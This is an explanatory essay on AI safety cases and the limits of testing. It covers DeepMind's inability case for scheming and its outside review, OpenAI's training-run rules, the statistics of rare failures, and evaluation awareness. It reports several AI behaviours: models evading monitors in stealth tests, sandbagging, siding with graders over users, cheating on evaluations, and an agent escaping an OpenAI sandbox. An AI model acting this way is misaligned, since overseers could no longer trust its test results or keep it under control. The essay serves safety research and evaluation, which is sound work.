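In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an inability case for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, they argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro, in internal deployment, "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". They considered how a scheming model could do damage from inside a company by sabotaging its code, research or decisions.

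The argument combines two abilities. Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and where it is running, together with the ability to use that knowledge. Let $H$ mean that the model could cause severe harm, $S$ that it has the stealth of the most skilled humans, and $A$ that it has at least basic situational awareness. DeepMind argued that

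$$H \Rightarrow (S \land A), \qquad \lnot S \lor \lnot A, \qquad \text{therefore } \lnot H$$

In words, the argument is that the model would need both abilities to cause severe harm and lacks at least one of them, so it can't cause that harm.

DeepMind argued that the model would need exceptional stealth by comparing it with an employee. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over their company. If a company watches its AI at least as closely as its staff, the AI would need to match those people's skill to do the same. To support its claim that the model would also need situational awareness, DeepMind cited expert writing on how models might come to deceive their developers.

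The claim that Gemini lacked at least one of the abilities came from five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In one stealth test, the model had to spot an opportunity for sabotage, take it and remove the traces. In another, it had to phrase forbidden content so that a monitoring system would miss it. The other three covered long-term strategic rule-breaking, patterns of oversight, and steering a person towards a bad decision. In most of the situational-awareness tests, the model couldn't finish its work until it recognised that it had to change a configuration file. DeepMind concluded that Gemini fell short of the human comparison group on stealth and did not reliably pass the situational-awareness tests.

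An argument of this form can look stronger than it is. If DeepMind were 90% sure that Gemini lacked stealth and 90% sure that it lacked situational awareness, and the two judgements were independent, DeepMind could be 99% sure that Gemini lacked at least one. But if one mistake, such as failing to draw out the model's full ability, could spoil both sets of tests, the true figure might be little better than 90%.

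DeepMind itself listed several defeaters, or reasons the argument might fail. A model might act too fast for people to follow, or be so good at coding that reviewers couldn't understand its work. Companies might save money by watching AI less closely than they watch staff. The model might have underperformed on purpose, and the human comparison figures were few and noisy. DeepMind still expected the case to hold for the model's immediate successors over the next four months.

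### What the outside reviewers found

Stephen Barrett and five colleagues each spent about a day a week for three months reviewing the case, or roughly four person-months. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the meaning of the top claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. They first read the paper separately so that they wouldn't influence one another, and they set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy.

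Barrett and colleagues praise the clear structure of DeepMind's argument, its thoughtful tests and the decision to release those tests for others to use. They also credit DeepMind with being unusually open about some of the ways its argument might fail, and with choosing a claim that doesn't require proving that the model is aligned, which would be harder.

The reviewers' first difficulty was with the top claim, because Phuong and colleagues did not define "severe harm" and another DeepMind paper left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers therefore had to define it themselves, as a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They also noticed that the top claim covered any severe harm from a misaligned model, while most of Phuong and colleagues' paper discussed only scheming. They understood from DeepMind that this was intentional,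 because DeepMind assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. This assumption makes the safety case depend even more heavily on oversight.

The paper also lacked a clear description of the system. The tests mostly examined the model by itself, but a working AI agent also has instructions, stored memories, tools, permissions and monitors, along with people who assign and check its work. The reviewers described this arrangement as 11 components, of which DeepMind's tests covered one. The other components matter because they can make up for abilities the model lacks. For example, the model doesn't need to work out where it is running if an engineer has pasted the network plan into its instructions, and it may need little stealth if it acts through a series of small, innocent-looking steps.

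"Internal deployment" was just as vague. It might have meant use within Google DeepMind, or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services such as Search, Gmail and Android. A mistake in an Android update could do thousands of times as much damage as one in a research group's test environment.

The reviewers then looked for counter-examples to the idea that ordinary oversight stops people from causing severe harm. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases, somebody with access to an important system caused a disaster without any skill at deception, because the usual checks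 failed.

Some of these examples are stronger than others. Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. The Knight Capital and CrowdStrike failures were also accidents, while DeepMind was mainly concerned with deliberate sabotage. CrowdStrike is still a serious problem for the argument, because a scheming model could submit a change like that on purpose and would only need to get it past one round of checks. The reviewers also mention the French bank Société Générale, which lost about €4.9 billion in 2008 because of a trader's bets. That may be the best of the three examples, since the trader deliberately concealed the bets while under supervision.

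The reviewers counted only about three distinct tests among the 11 for situational awareness. Nine tested essentially one ability, noticing that a configuration file had to change, and the other two involved repairing a broken tool and finding information in logs. A model that understood its situation would still have failed the tests if it was bad at using tools or chose not to act. Most of the tests also lasted a single session, so they could miss awareness that builds up as an agent stores notes from one job to the next.

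Only two of the five stealth tests, covering up sabotage and evading the monitor, gave DeepMind's claim much support. A model that failed at long-term rule-breaking could just have been bad at planning. The test in which models tried to influence people's decisions counted slightly against the claim, because the models succeeded without detection 35–56% of the time.

To weigh such results, the reviewers asked how much more likely each one would be if the claim were true than if it were false. For a claim $C$ and evidence $E$, this is the ratio

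$$\frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \lnot C)}$$

Suppose a model that lacks dangerous stealth has a 95% chance of failing a stealth test, and a model that would be dangerously stealthy in real use has a 60% chance. The first model is then about 1.6 times as likely to fail as the second. Someone who started with even odds and saw a model fail should be only 61% confident that it lacks dangerous stealth. If the dangerous model had only a 5% chance of failing, the same result would raise that confidence to 95%.

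The reviewers graded the support for claims in words because they thought numbers would be too subjective. For both stealth and situational awareness, they found moderate support for the claim that Gemini did badly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the ability in real use. They thought tests of behaviour can't by themselves justify deploying a system that might cause severe harm, partly because of the statistical limits of testing. They also wanted evidence about how the company manages changes, protects its test software from the model and resists commercial pressure.

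They also described ways disaster could happen without scheming. In one, an engineer lets a coding agent work on systems close to live services. The agent changes some traffic settings, and the automated checks pass. A colleague approves the change, which then brings down cloud services for airlines and hospitals under ordinary load. Read literally, the top claim in DeepMind's paper would cover a misaligned agent that caused such an accident without any deception, though DeepMind could fairly say that the paper was not about accidents of this kind.

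How much the review counts against DeepMind depends on whether DeepMind used the safety case for a real deployment decision or meant it as research. The reviewers couldn't tell which, but they applied the standard for a deployment decision. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the case, while DeepMind's safety policy describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory. Most of the gaps are things to fix next time if the case was a research exercise, but they are much more serious if it helped to decide whether Gemini was safe to use. The reviewers say these shortcomings reflect the state of the field as a whole.

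The case would not have stayed valid for long anyway. DeepMind had good commercial reasons to give its models more situational awareness, because an agent that understands its circumstances is more useful. DeepMind expected the case to hold for four months, and a three-month review that started on the day of publication would have taken up most of that time. The actual review appeared in April 2026, nearly a year after the case.

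### OpenAI's rules for training runs

OpenAI wants to apply the method earlier, while a model is still being trained. In its September 2026 guidelines for training runs, OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star". It doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed.

Under OpenAI's guidelines, the safety documentation for a training run should cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, according to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for a Chinese financial news site. During training, staff and AI agents would look for flawed tasks that reward cheating and track whether the model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test. The company would keep tamper-proof records of what its agents do. If nobody responded to a high-priority alarm within a set time,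 the run would pause automatically.

A staff member other than the author would then write a dissenting report, identifying flaws in the argument and estimating the risk separately. The training team would have to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the result, and each could veto the run. If someone later found a problem that might invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI would immediately start its plan for pausing every affected run. The source reports that OpenAI was still putting these recommendations into practice.

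This gives the case a usable expiry condition. DeepMind's reviewers complained that its four-month limit wasn't tied to anything measurable, whereas people can recognise and act on a newly discovered hole in a sandbox. It is less clear what counts as a sufficient answer to the dissenting report, and the leaders who decide also work for the company that wants the model.

The policy OpenAI published in November 2026 describes safeguards that a safety case could cite as evidence. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that training takes place without an internet connection, and that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the network. OpenAI can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of someone giving the order.

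These measures would mostly support a control argument, and the 35 seconds show why such an argument needs details. At the average rate of Knight Capital's runaway software, a system could send about 52,000 orders and lose $6 million in 35 seconds. That is far less than the $460 million Knight lost, but the 35 seconds start only after somebody notices the problem and gives the order to stop.

### The danger of arguing for safety

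An author whose job is to show that a system is safe will tend to notice evidence that it is. This is confirmation bias, and a developer that will profit from the system has an added reason to give in to it. Feakins and colleagues discuss a criticism by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they distort what people believe. He would prefer developers to focus on collecting evidence.

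A poorly prepared safety case can miss a fatal risk. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod fleet for the Ministry of Defence only a few years earlier, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. An inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave reported in October 2009 that competent work on the safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

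Instead, many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for some 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear to its customer. Safety engineers call such work "paper safety". An AI developer that has released a dozen models without a disaster could easily fall into the same habit, even though its track record is much shorter than the Nimrod's.

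The Nimrod disaster shows that writing a safety case, even with an independent adviser, gives no protection when nobody involved is trying to find fault with the system. It doesn't show that safety cases make people careless, since people who already believe an aircraft is safe might be just as careless with a checklist.

One remedy is to have someone argue the other side. Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", to turn their writers' attention towards danger. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers should have risk cases reviewed alongside safety cases. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were supposed to replace safety cases, and that the Ministry of Defence considered the idea and rejected it. But that history matters little if arguing the other side exposes faults. Barrett and colleagues wrote three counter-cases against DeepMind, criticising its use of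 tests, its faith in human oversight and its neglect of the organisation around the model. OpenAI's dissenting report has the same purpose.

A written case also makes bias easier to catch. DeepMind had included a claim about human oversight in a diagram and labelled its evidence "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers looked for the examples and didn't find them. The missing support would have been much harder to notice if DeepMind had published only its test results and a general assurance of safety.

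### Whether safety engineering can be applied to AI

Feakins and colleagues support safety cases but think that AI researchers use the name without following enough of the method. They mainly object that the work starts too late. In established industries, engineers begin a safety case when they begin the design and maintain it until the system goes out of use, whereas AI researchers tend to write one for a finished model, to justify deploying it. They argue that aircraft are safe because of decisions that engineers made throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

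An AI developer that starts earlier might change the training data so that the model learns less about biological weapons, or decide not to build a more powerful design because people couldn't follow its reasoning. Tests on the finished model come too late to influence either choice.

Feakins and colleagues also find technical faults. In the UK institute's template for cyberattacks, they point to a claim that a system poses no risk of a novel attack. The template gives evidence for this claim but no argument for why that evidence is enough. DeepMind's reviewers found the same omission in the case for Gemini. The omission matters because the doubtful step in both cases is inferring from a model's poor test scores that it can't do harm in real use.

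More broadly, they argue that AI researchers justify safety cases by pointing to the method's success in industries such as nuclear power. That success doesn't support using safety cases for AI if the researchers leave out the techniques behind it.

Clymer and colleagues focus their safety case framework on deployment but say that developers could adapt it to decisions about training, which OpenAI has since started to do. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) proposes a fuller approach that keeps the discipline of older safety cases. It calls for each case to suit its context, be traceable, and be as demanding as the risk requires, and it covers society as well as the technology. Building safety into a model is harder than building it into an aircraft. An engineer can say which part keeps a wing attached and why it is strong enough, but nobody can yet explain a model's honesty in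 this way, because it came from training rather than design.

AI also differs from the complicated machines that safety engineers mostly deal with. Those machines fail by accident, whereas a scheming model might wait until an inspection is over before misbehaving. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) states that safety assurance usually concentrates on harm from intended use and leaves adversarial use aside. Following established practice more closely would therefore fix some of the faults in AI safety cases, but it wouldn't provide a method for dealing with a system that works against its inspectors.

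Long, who studies in the safety assurance community at the University of York, doubts that engineers can take even the first steps of a safety case for a highly capable agent. They normally begin by drawing a boundary around the system. They overlook risks they are responsible for if they draw it too tightly, and have to answer for things they can't control if they draw it too widely. They then specify the conditions in which the system will operate. Both tasks are manageable for a lift, which stays inside its shaft. But an agent might write itself a new tool, rent a server, start copies of itself and persuade an employee to give it a password. It is hard to say which of these belong to the system and which to its environment, or to list in advance the conditions the agent might meet.

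Listing the hazards is difficult for a similar reason. A capable agent is useful partly because it finds ways of reaching a goal that people didn't think of, and some of those may be dangerous. Long argues that these are scientific problems, the same ones researchers study in agent foundations, which tries to explain in general terms what goal-directed systems are and how they behave. On this view, more careful engineering won't be enough without progress on the science.

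But engineers don't need a complete theory of agents to do better than DeepMind did in 2025. Barrett and colleagues point out that engineers can improve a model of the system without fully understanding the AI's inner workings. Their own 11-part description took a small team part of three months. A developer can also restrict the agent. If it has no internet connection, no money and access to only one set of files, engineers have far fewer situations to consider. Long's objection applies again if the agent gets out, as one did from an OpenAI sandbox before the September pause, and it applies fully to agents that people want to use freely in the outside world.

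Westover concludes more broadly that nobody knows, "even in theory", how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so reviewers would have to rely on unprincipled judgement, under heavy pressure to let development continue. Companies would carry on much as before, "but now with a stamp of approval", and reviewers might favour some companies over others for reasons unrelated to safety.

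"Even in theory" is too strong, because a control argument could in principle cover a model that is dangerous without safeguards but can't get past the ones in place. Westover's point about practice is stronger, since the safety case for Gemini relied on untested assumptions about oversight even though DeepMind believed the model was too weak to scheme. A convincing case would be harder to make for a model that could scheme.

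If nobody can make a convincing safety case for a dangerous model, a strict reviewer would reject every case, and a rule requiring safety cases would amount to a ban on such models. Westover lists an overlong pause among the method's lesser risks, but expects reviewers to give in long before that. The rule could therefore stop a company altogether or only add paperwork, depending on whether the reviewer is willing and able to refuse.

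## What a clean record in testing can prove

The simplest argument that an AI system is safe is that people have tested it many times and nothing has gone wrong. Spelled out, it has five premises:

1. The tests resemble real use.
2. The trials are independent, so one result doesn't affect the chance of another.
3. The system that people will use is the one the testers tried.
4. The testers would have noticed any failure.
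5. They found none.

If all five hold, failures are probably rare. How rare depends on the number of trials. A system that fails with probability $p$ on each trial has a $(1-p)^n$ chance of getting through $n$ independent trials without a failure. The higher $p$ is, the less likely a clean record becomes, and statisticians usually rule out any value that would have produced one less than 5% of the time. The highest value left is the solution of $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, which is

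$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because $-\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly 3.

After 10,000 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a chatbot that answers a billion questions a day would fail 300,000 times daily. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the tests can't show that. Aviation regulators want failure rates on the order of less than one in a billion hours. To show that a system is that reliable, testers would need to run it for about 3 billion hours, or some 340,000 years, without a failure.

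Public safety tests usually have far fewer than 10,000 trials. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates that a model that refuses all of them could still fail up to 0.57% of the time, or about once in 174 requests. A model that failed once in 1,000 requests would have a 59% chance of a perfect score. If it failed once in 100, that chance would be only 0.5%, so this small test is good at ruling out common failures. Kaur wants developers to report what each test can rule out, and rejects the view that such tests are close to worthless.

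### Checking the premises

The limit of $3/n$ applies only to inputs chosen in the same way as the test inputs. A model that has answered 10,000 questions in English without a failure could fail on every question in Swahili. Kaur compared two sets of harmful test requests with 9,089 questions that real people had asked chatbots, and found the test requests more than three times as similar to each other as to the real questions. This difference would matter less if the test requests resembled real attacks, as their designers intended, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

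Ordinary samples of use also contain few people who are looking for failures. *SCARCE* (2026), a paper on estimating rare failures, therefore models a population of users in which a chosen share are attackers. If one request in 10,000 came from an attacker, and 1 in 100 of those requests succeeded, a chatbot that never failed anyone else would still fail 1,000 times in a billion requests. Once an attacker found a request that worked, thousands of other people could copy it.

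Testers can also form a "red team" to search for failures. Kaur counts a red team's whole campaign as one trial, because each attempt builds on the last, but that trial can be very informative. If a team would break 90% of dangerous models and only 10% of acceptable ones, a single unsuccessful campaign divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. Ordinary testing would take about 4,400 requests without a failure to provide the same evidence, if a dangerous model failed once in 1,000 requests and an acceptable one half as often. To do this calculation, outsiders need to know how often the team succeeds against a model known to have the dangerous ability, and developers almost never publish that figure.

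Some uses of AI can't be rehearsed. Testers can't put a model in charge of a country's food supply during a real war, or have it design its own successor and then wait ten years for the results. They have to use simplified versions of these tasks, and a model might behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that this recognition is becoming more common.

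Trials are often less independent than they look. Test writers often write families of requests by rewording a template, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. The usual correction divides the number of trials by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the size of a family and $\rho$ is the correlation within it. With 25 versions of each template and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. Ten thousand trials are then equivalent to about 2,900 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 3 in 10,000 to roughly 10 in 10,000.

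Developers don't always publish enough for anyone to make this correction. Anthropic reported that for four of 328 test requests, its Claude 2 model gave a response worse than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each request, but Kaur points out that it didn't report what share of the 1,640 responses were harmful, which is the rate that matters to users.

Copies of a model are even less independent because they share the same weights. If 50,000 copies run side by side under the same conditions, they may amount to little more than one trial. Their failures would also happen together. At a rate of three failures per 10,000 days of use, 50,000 unrelated systems would produce about 15 failures a day, while identical copies might run without failure for nine years and then all fail on the same day.

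A clean record, like a safety case, covers only one version of a system, so strictly speaking testers should restart the count of trials after every change. Most of the old evidence probably still applies after a small change, but it is hard to know in advance which changes are small. CrowdStrike's faulty update, for example, changed only some configuration data.

Finally, testers may miss failures. With thousands of answers to check, they often leave the scoring to another AI model. If the scoring model detects 60% of failures, the upper limit becomes $3/(0.6n)$, or 5 in 10,000 instead of 3. Some kinds of failure might never be detected. If the model being tested hid a subtle flaw in each of 10,000 programs, and nobody could find the flaws, its record would still be clean.

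### Why testing can't establish very high reliability

Engineers met these problems long before modern AI, when computers began to control aircraft. Two papers from 1993 explain why testing couldn't solve them. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight-control system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait 1.14 million years, on average, to see a failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

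Repairing faults as they appear doesn't help much. The most frequent faults show up first, so each later one takes longer to find, and fixing it makes less difference. Butler and Finelli extrapolated this trend from a program whose testers had removed six faults. They estimated that the testers would have to remove 23 to reach the target, and that the last of these would take over 300,000 years to appear.

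Another idea was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let them vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But when the researchers Knight and Leveson ran a million inputs through 27 versions of one program, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. One reason is that an input hard for one team's program tends to be hard for the others.

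Testing may not reveal this overlap in failures when programs are more reliable. Butler and Finelli imagine versions of a program that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours, about a thousand times as often as they would if their failures were independent. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure. AI developers who use one model to check another face the same difficulty, which may be worse if both models learned from similar data.

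Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how much a clean record should change someone's mind. In Bayesian statistics, this depends on the person's prior belief, meaning how likely they thought each failure rate was before the test. For someone who starts with a kind of complete ignorance, the chance that a system will run for another $t$ hours after $t_0$ hours without a failure is

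$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%. The chance of another million is about 0.1%.

Someone who starts out more confident in a system can draw a stronger conclusion from testing it, but most of that confidence has to exist before the test. Littlewood and Strigini worked out what someone would need to believe beforehand to give a system even odds of surviving a million hours after only 1,000 hours without failure. In one of their examples, the person already put the chance at 46%, and the test raised it by four percentage points.

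A clean record can change opinions much more when the suspected failure rate is high. In an example using Kaur's figures, someone thinks a model is equally likely to fail once in 100 requests or once in 200. After 520 requests without a failure, the probability they assign to the higher rate falls from 50% to 7%. If the choice is between one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, it falls only to 44%.

Engineers can get a strong prior from a simple design or long experience with similar systems. A developer's past success gives only limited assurance. Littlewood and Strigini show that someone who starts from ignorance and sees a method succeed $n$ times out of $n$ should expect it to succeed next time with probability $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After 12 safe models, this leaves about a 7% chance that the thirteenth is unsafe. The formula also applies only if the new model is no different in kind from the earlier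 ones, which is doubtful if its developer built it to do things the earlier ones couldn't.

Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the wider system so that it doesn't need such reliable software. Under guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry at the time, engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Any further safety had to come from separate equipment. AI developers could follow the same rule by keeping a model away from anything where one failure in 10,000 would be intolerable, unless a different kind of safeguard could catch the failure.

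### Testing a million copies at once

AI developers have a great advantage over aircraft manufacturers because they can copy a model and run a million tests in parallel. The 3 billion hours of testing would then take 3,000 hours, or about four months. At a dollar per hour for each copy, the testing would cost $3 billion, which is a lot for a test, but the largest technology companies could afford it.

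Fast testing helps most with systems that seldom act. Butler and Finelli calculate that testers should expect to wait 1.14 million years for a failure in a program that makes ten decisions a second. For a program that makes one decision a day, the wait drops to 1.3 years if testers can check each decision in a tenth of a second. They warn that each decision usually takes longer to check in slower systems, but an AI model that approves one large loan a day might well be an exception.

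But a million copies running for an hour are not equivalent to one copy running for a million hours. If a problem appears only after an agent has built up six months of notes, four months of testing won't reveal it, no matter how many copies run. The simulations also have to differ enough from each other to count as separate trials. So cheap computing makes a large $n$ much easier to get, but does little to make the tests resemble real use.

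### Forecasting failures from smaller samples

When failures are too rare to count, researchers can look at how close the model came to failing. A language model picks its words at random according to probabilities it calculates, so even when it refuses a harmful request, there was usually a small chance it would comply. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this chance the request's elicitation probability. For one exact wording of a harmful answer, they can compute it directly from the model's probabilities, without waiting for the answer to appear.

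They found that the highest elicitation probabilities grow in a fairly regular way as the number of requests increases. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one request in $n$ exceeds. Then, for large $n$,

$$-\ln Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-k}$$

where $C$ and $k$ are constants that they fit to the ten most dangerous requests in the test set. For example, $Q$ might be $10^{-8}$ at 100 requests and $10^{-4}$ at 1,000. The exponent has halved with a tenfold increase, so the forecast is $10^{-2}$ at 10,000 requests and $10^{-1}$ at 100,000. A developer who had seen nothing but refusals in 1,000 requests would then expect the worst of 100,000 to succeed about once in every ten attempts.

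Jones and colleagues tried this on several Claude models, with requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their settings the figure was 72%, and the forecast was too low in about a third of cases. In another experiment, which used only multiple-choice questions, they gave a model many sets of background instructions and forecast how likely it would be to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving action under the worst of them.

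The method assumes that later requests come from the same source as the test requests and that users don't adapt to the model. Jones and colleagues suggest small beta tests to make the first assumption more realistic, and continued monitoring after release to update the forecast. They tested extrapolations of at most three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 requests to a billion would take six. They think the method could work over that range, but nobody has tested whether it does.

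Later researchers have worked on measuring the elicitation probabilities themselves. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer to each request, it complied with 1.6% of them. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of them. A single refusal is thus weak evidence that a model will refuse even the same request again.

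To avoid taking so many samples, Angell and colleagues make an unsafe version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, and then correct for the difference. Let $p(y)$ be the original model's probability of giving answer $y$, let $q(y)$ be the unsafe version's, and let $h(y)$ be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. After $N$ samples from the unsafe version, the estimated failure rate of the original is

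$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}\,h(y_i)$$

If the unsafe version gives a certain harmful answer one time in ten and the original would give it one time in a million, each time that answer appears in testing counts as one 100,000th of a failure. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also varied greatly with the wording of a request. When the researchers reworded a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance that a model called Phi-4 would give a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19%.

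Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, trained an unsafe version of the model by adjusting its weights, and used it to estimate the probability of events as rare as one in a billion. In the tests that were easiest to verify, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events rarer than one in 10 million. But the events were easy to check, such as whether particular tokens appeared, and the larger of the two models had only about 2.6 billion parameters. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, concentrated their samples on half-finished answers that seemed likely to end badly, without using an unsafe version.

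If an unsafe version of a model seldom fails in the ways the original would, researchers will usually underestimate how often the original fails, and they may not be able to tell from the samples that anything is missing. They also have to specify a failure before they can estimate its probability. These methods are therefore promising for measuring how often a model fails in a particular way, but much less useful against failures that nobody has thought of.

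### Failures that allow no second attempt

People usually make a technology reliable by letting it fail, then finding and fixing the cause. Yang and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that deletes a company's working database in a single rare run. The company might never recover the data, but it and everyone else could still learn from the mistake. If an AI system killed everyone or permanently took control away from people, nobody could correct the next version.

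Developers would have to prevent failures like these on the first attempt. All their evidence would come from situations in which the system couldn't do such damage, so a clean record might reflect only a lack of opportunity and be a poor guide to what the system would do with more power.

The usual reply is that developers can deploy a system gradually, starting with a few users and little authority and extending both as long as nothing serious goes wrong. Minor failures would then expose a problem before it caused a major failure. If CrowdStrike had sent its update to 1,000 computers first, it would probably have noticed the fault before crashing millions. When the agent escaped from OpenAI's sandbox, the company paused its work, which is how gradual deployment should go.

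Littlewood and Strigini considered a similar strategy, in which engineers make a series of small improvements and keep each version in use long enough to build up a convincing record. They thought it could work where the interactions between a system's parts are simple and well understood. In some large programs, though, repairs eventually become as likely to make things worse as better. Nobody understands the interactions inside a frontier model well enough to rule out the same problem there.

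Their formula also gives a rough estimate of the risk of each increase in use. For someone who starts from ignorance, doubling a system's total hours of use carries a 50% chance of the first failure, and adding 10% carries a 9% chance. Those odds are acceptable for a laptop crash but not for the end of humanity. Littlewood and Strigini admit that complete ignorance is unrealistic. Someone with good reasons to trust the system would expect better odds, but those reasons would have to come from something other than the clean record.

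Gradual deployment works best when small failures of the same kind come before large ones. An agent that might one day black out a city by misreading a sensor will probably misread a few sensors harmlessly first. The method is much weaker against failures that become possible only at a certain level of ability or authority. Developers can learn a good deal by approaching that level slowly, but at some point they will give a system the power to do irreversible harm for the first time, and no earlier trial will have tested what it does with that power.

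## What tests show when the model may know it is being tested

A frontier model can pick up on signs that distinguish a test from real work, so it may behave well in a test only because it has noticed the test. Engineers testing a bridge may choose the wrong lorries, but they don't have this problem, because a bridge carries test lorries in the same way as it carries ordinary traffic.

In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency found that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only then. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers did this deliberately, but an AI developer could get a similar result by accident if it rewarded good behaviour mostly in situations that look like tests.

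A model can also change its approach in the middle of a test. Lu (2026) points out in *Safe AI Evaluation* that an AI agent, unlike ordinary software, may respond to a failed test case by planning again, trying another tool or finding a route to the goal that the testers didn't expect. A capable agent may also notice that someone is monitoring it, and then behave differently or hide what it can do.

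Bengio and colleagues describe an evaluation gap, in which a model's pre-release test results don't reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be in the real world. Models have become better at telling tests from real use, and they more often exploit loopholes in the tests. Dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected until after release.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, put an agent called OpenClaw inside a sandbox. According to *Updates on AISI's work*, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research, even though AISI had taken some countermeasures.

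### Four explanations for a misleading result

Suppose an AI agent pays invoices for a company. In 5,000 test runs it never sent money to an unapproved account, but after release it does so once in every 400 payments. At that rate the testers should have seen about 12 failures.

One possible explanation is evaluation awareness, meaning that the model recognised the tests and was more careful as a result. Awareness alone does not invalidate a test, because the result is still accurate if the model would have been just as careful with real money.

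Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance. The agent might have pretended that it couldn't get round the company's payment limits, so that the company would see no need for stronger ones. To sandbag, a model must recognise the test and also have some reason to do badly.

A model may also have learned to do whatever it expects its grader to reward. If the testers graded the agent's written reports and seldom checked the bank statements, it could have learned to write reassuring reports. It wouldn't need to tell tests from real work, because it would write reassuring reports in both.

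The most mundane explanation is that the tests didn't match real use. Perhaps all the test invoices were neatly typed, while many of the real ones are blurred photographs. In that case, the agent would have made the same mistakes in testing if the tests had included such photographs.

To find out which explanation is right, testers can change one thing at a time. If the agent fails when they switch to real invoices, the problem was the old test invoices. If it fails on the old invoices once they remove signs of a test, such as an obviously invented company name, it was probably behaving well because it recognised the test. To check for grader-pleasing, they can tell the agent that the scorer and the company's accountant want different things, and see whose wishes it follows. To check for sandbagging, they can train the model briefly on correct answers. A few examples can't teach a difficult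 skill, so if the skill appears after this training, the model probably already had it.

A low score doesn't prove sandbagging, though, because the model may only have run out of computing power. AISI's updates report that agents' measured abilities change when testers raise the cap on how much computing power an agent may use. A model that cheats, on the other hand, can appear to have a skill it lacks. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its evaluations of cyberattack capabilities.

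### Siding with the grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tested directly for grader-pleasing. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run that included no safety training, and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. A model that had learned to get high scores rather than to help people should side with the grader.

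Later versions sided with the grader more. Because all the versions came from the same run, the most likely cause is the additional reinforcement learning the later ones had received. This is worrying because ordinary tests can't easily distinguish models that side with the grader from models that side with users. Both kinds give the same answers when the grading matches what users want, as testers normally intend.

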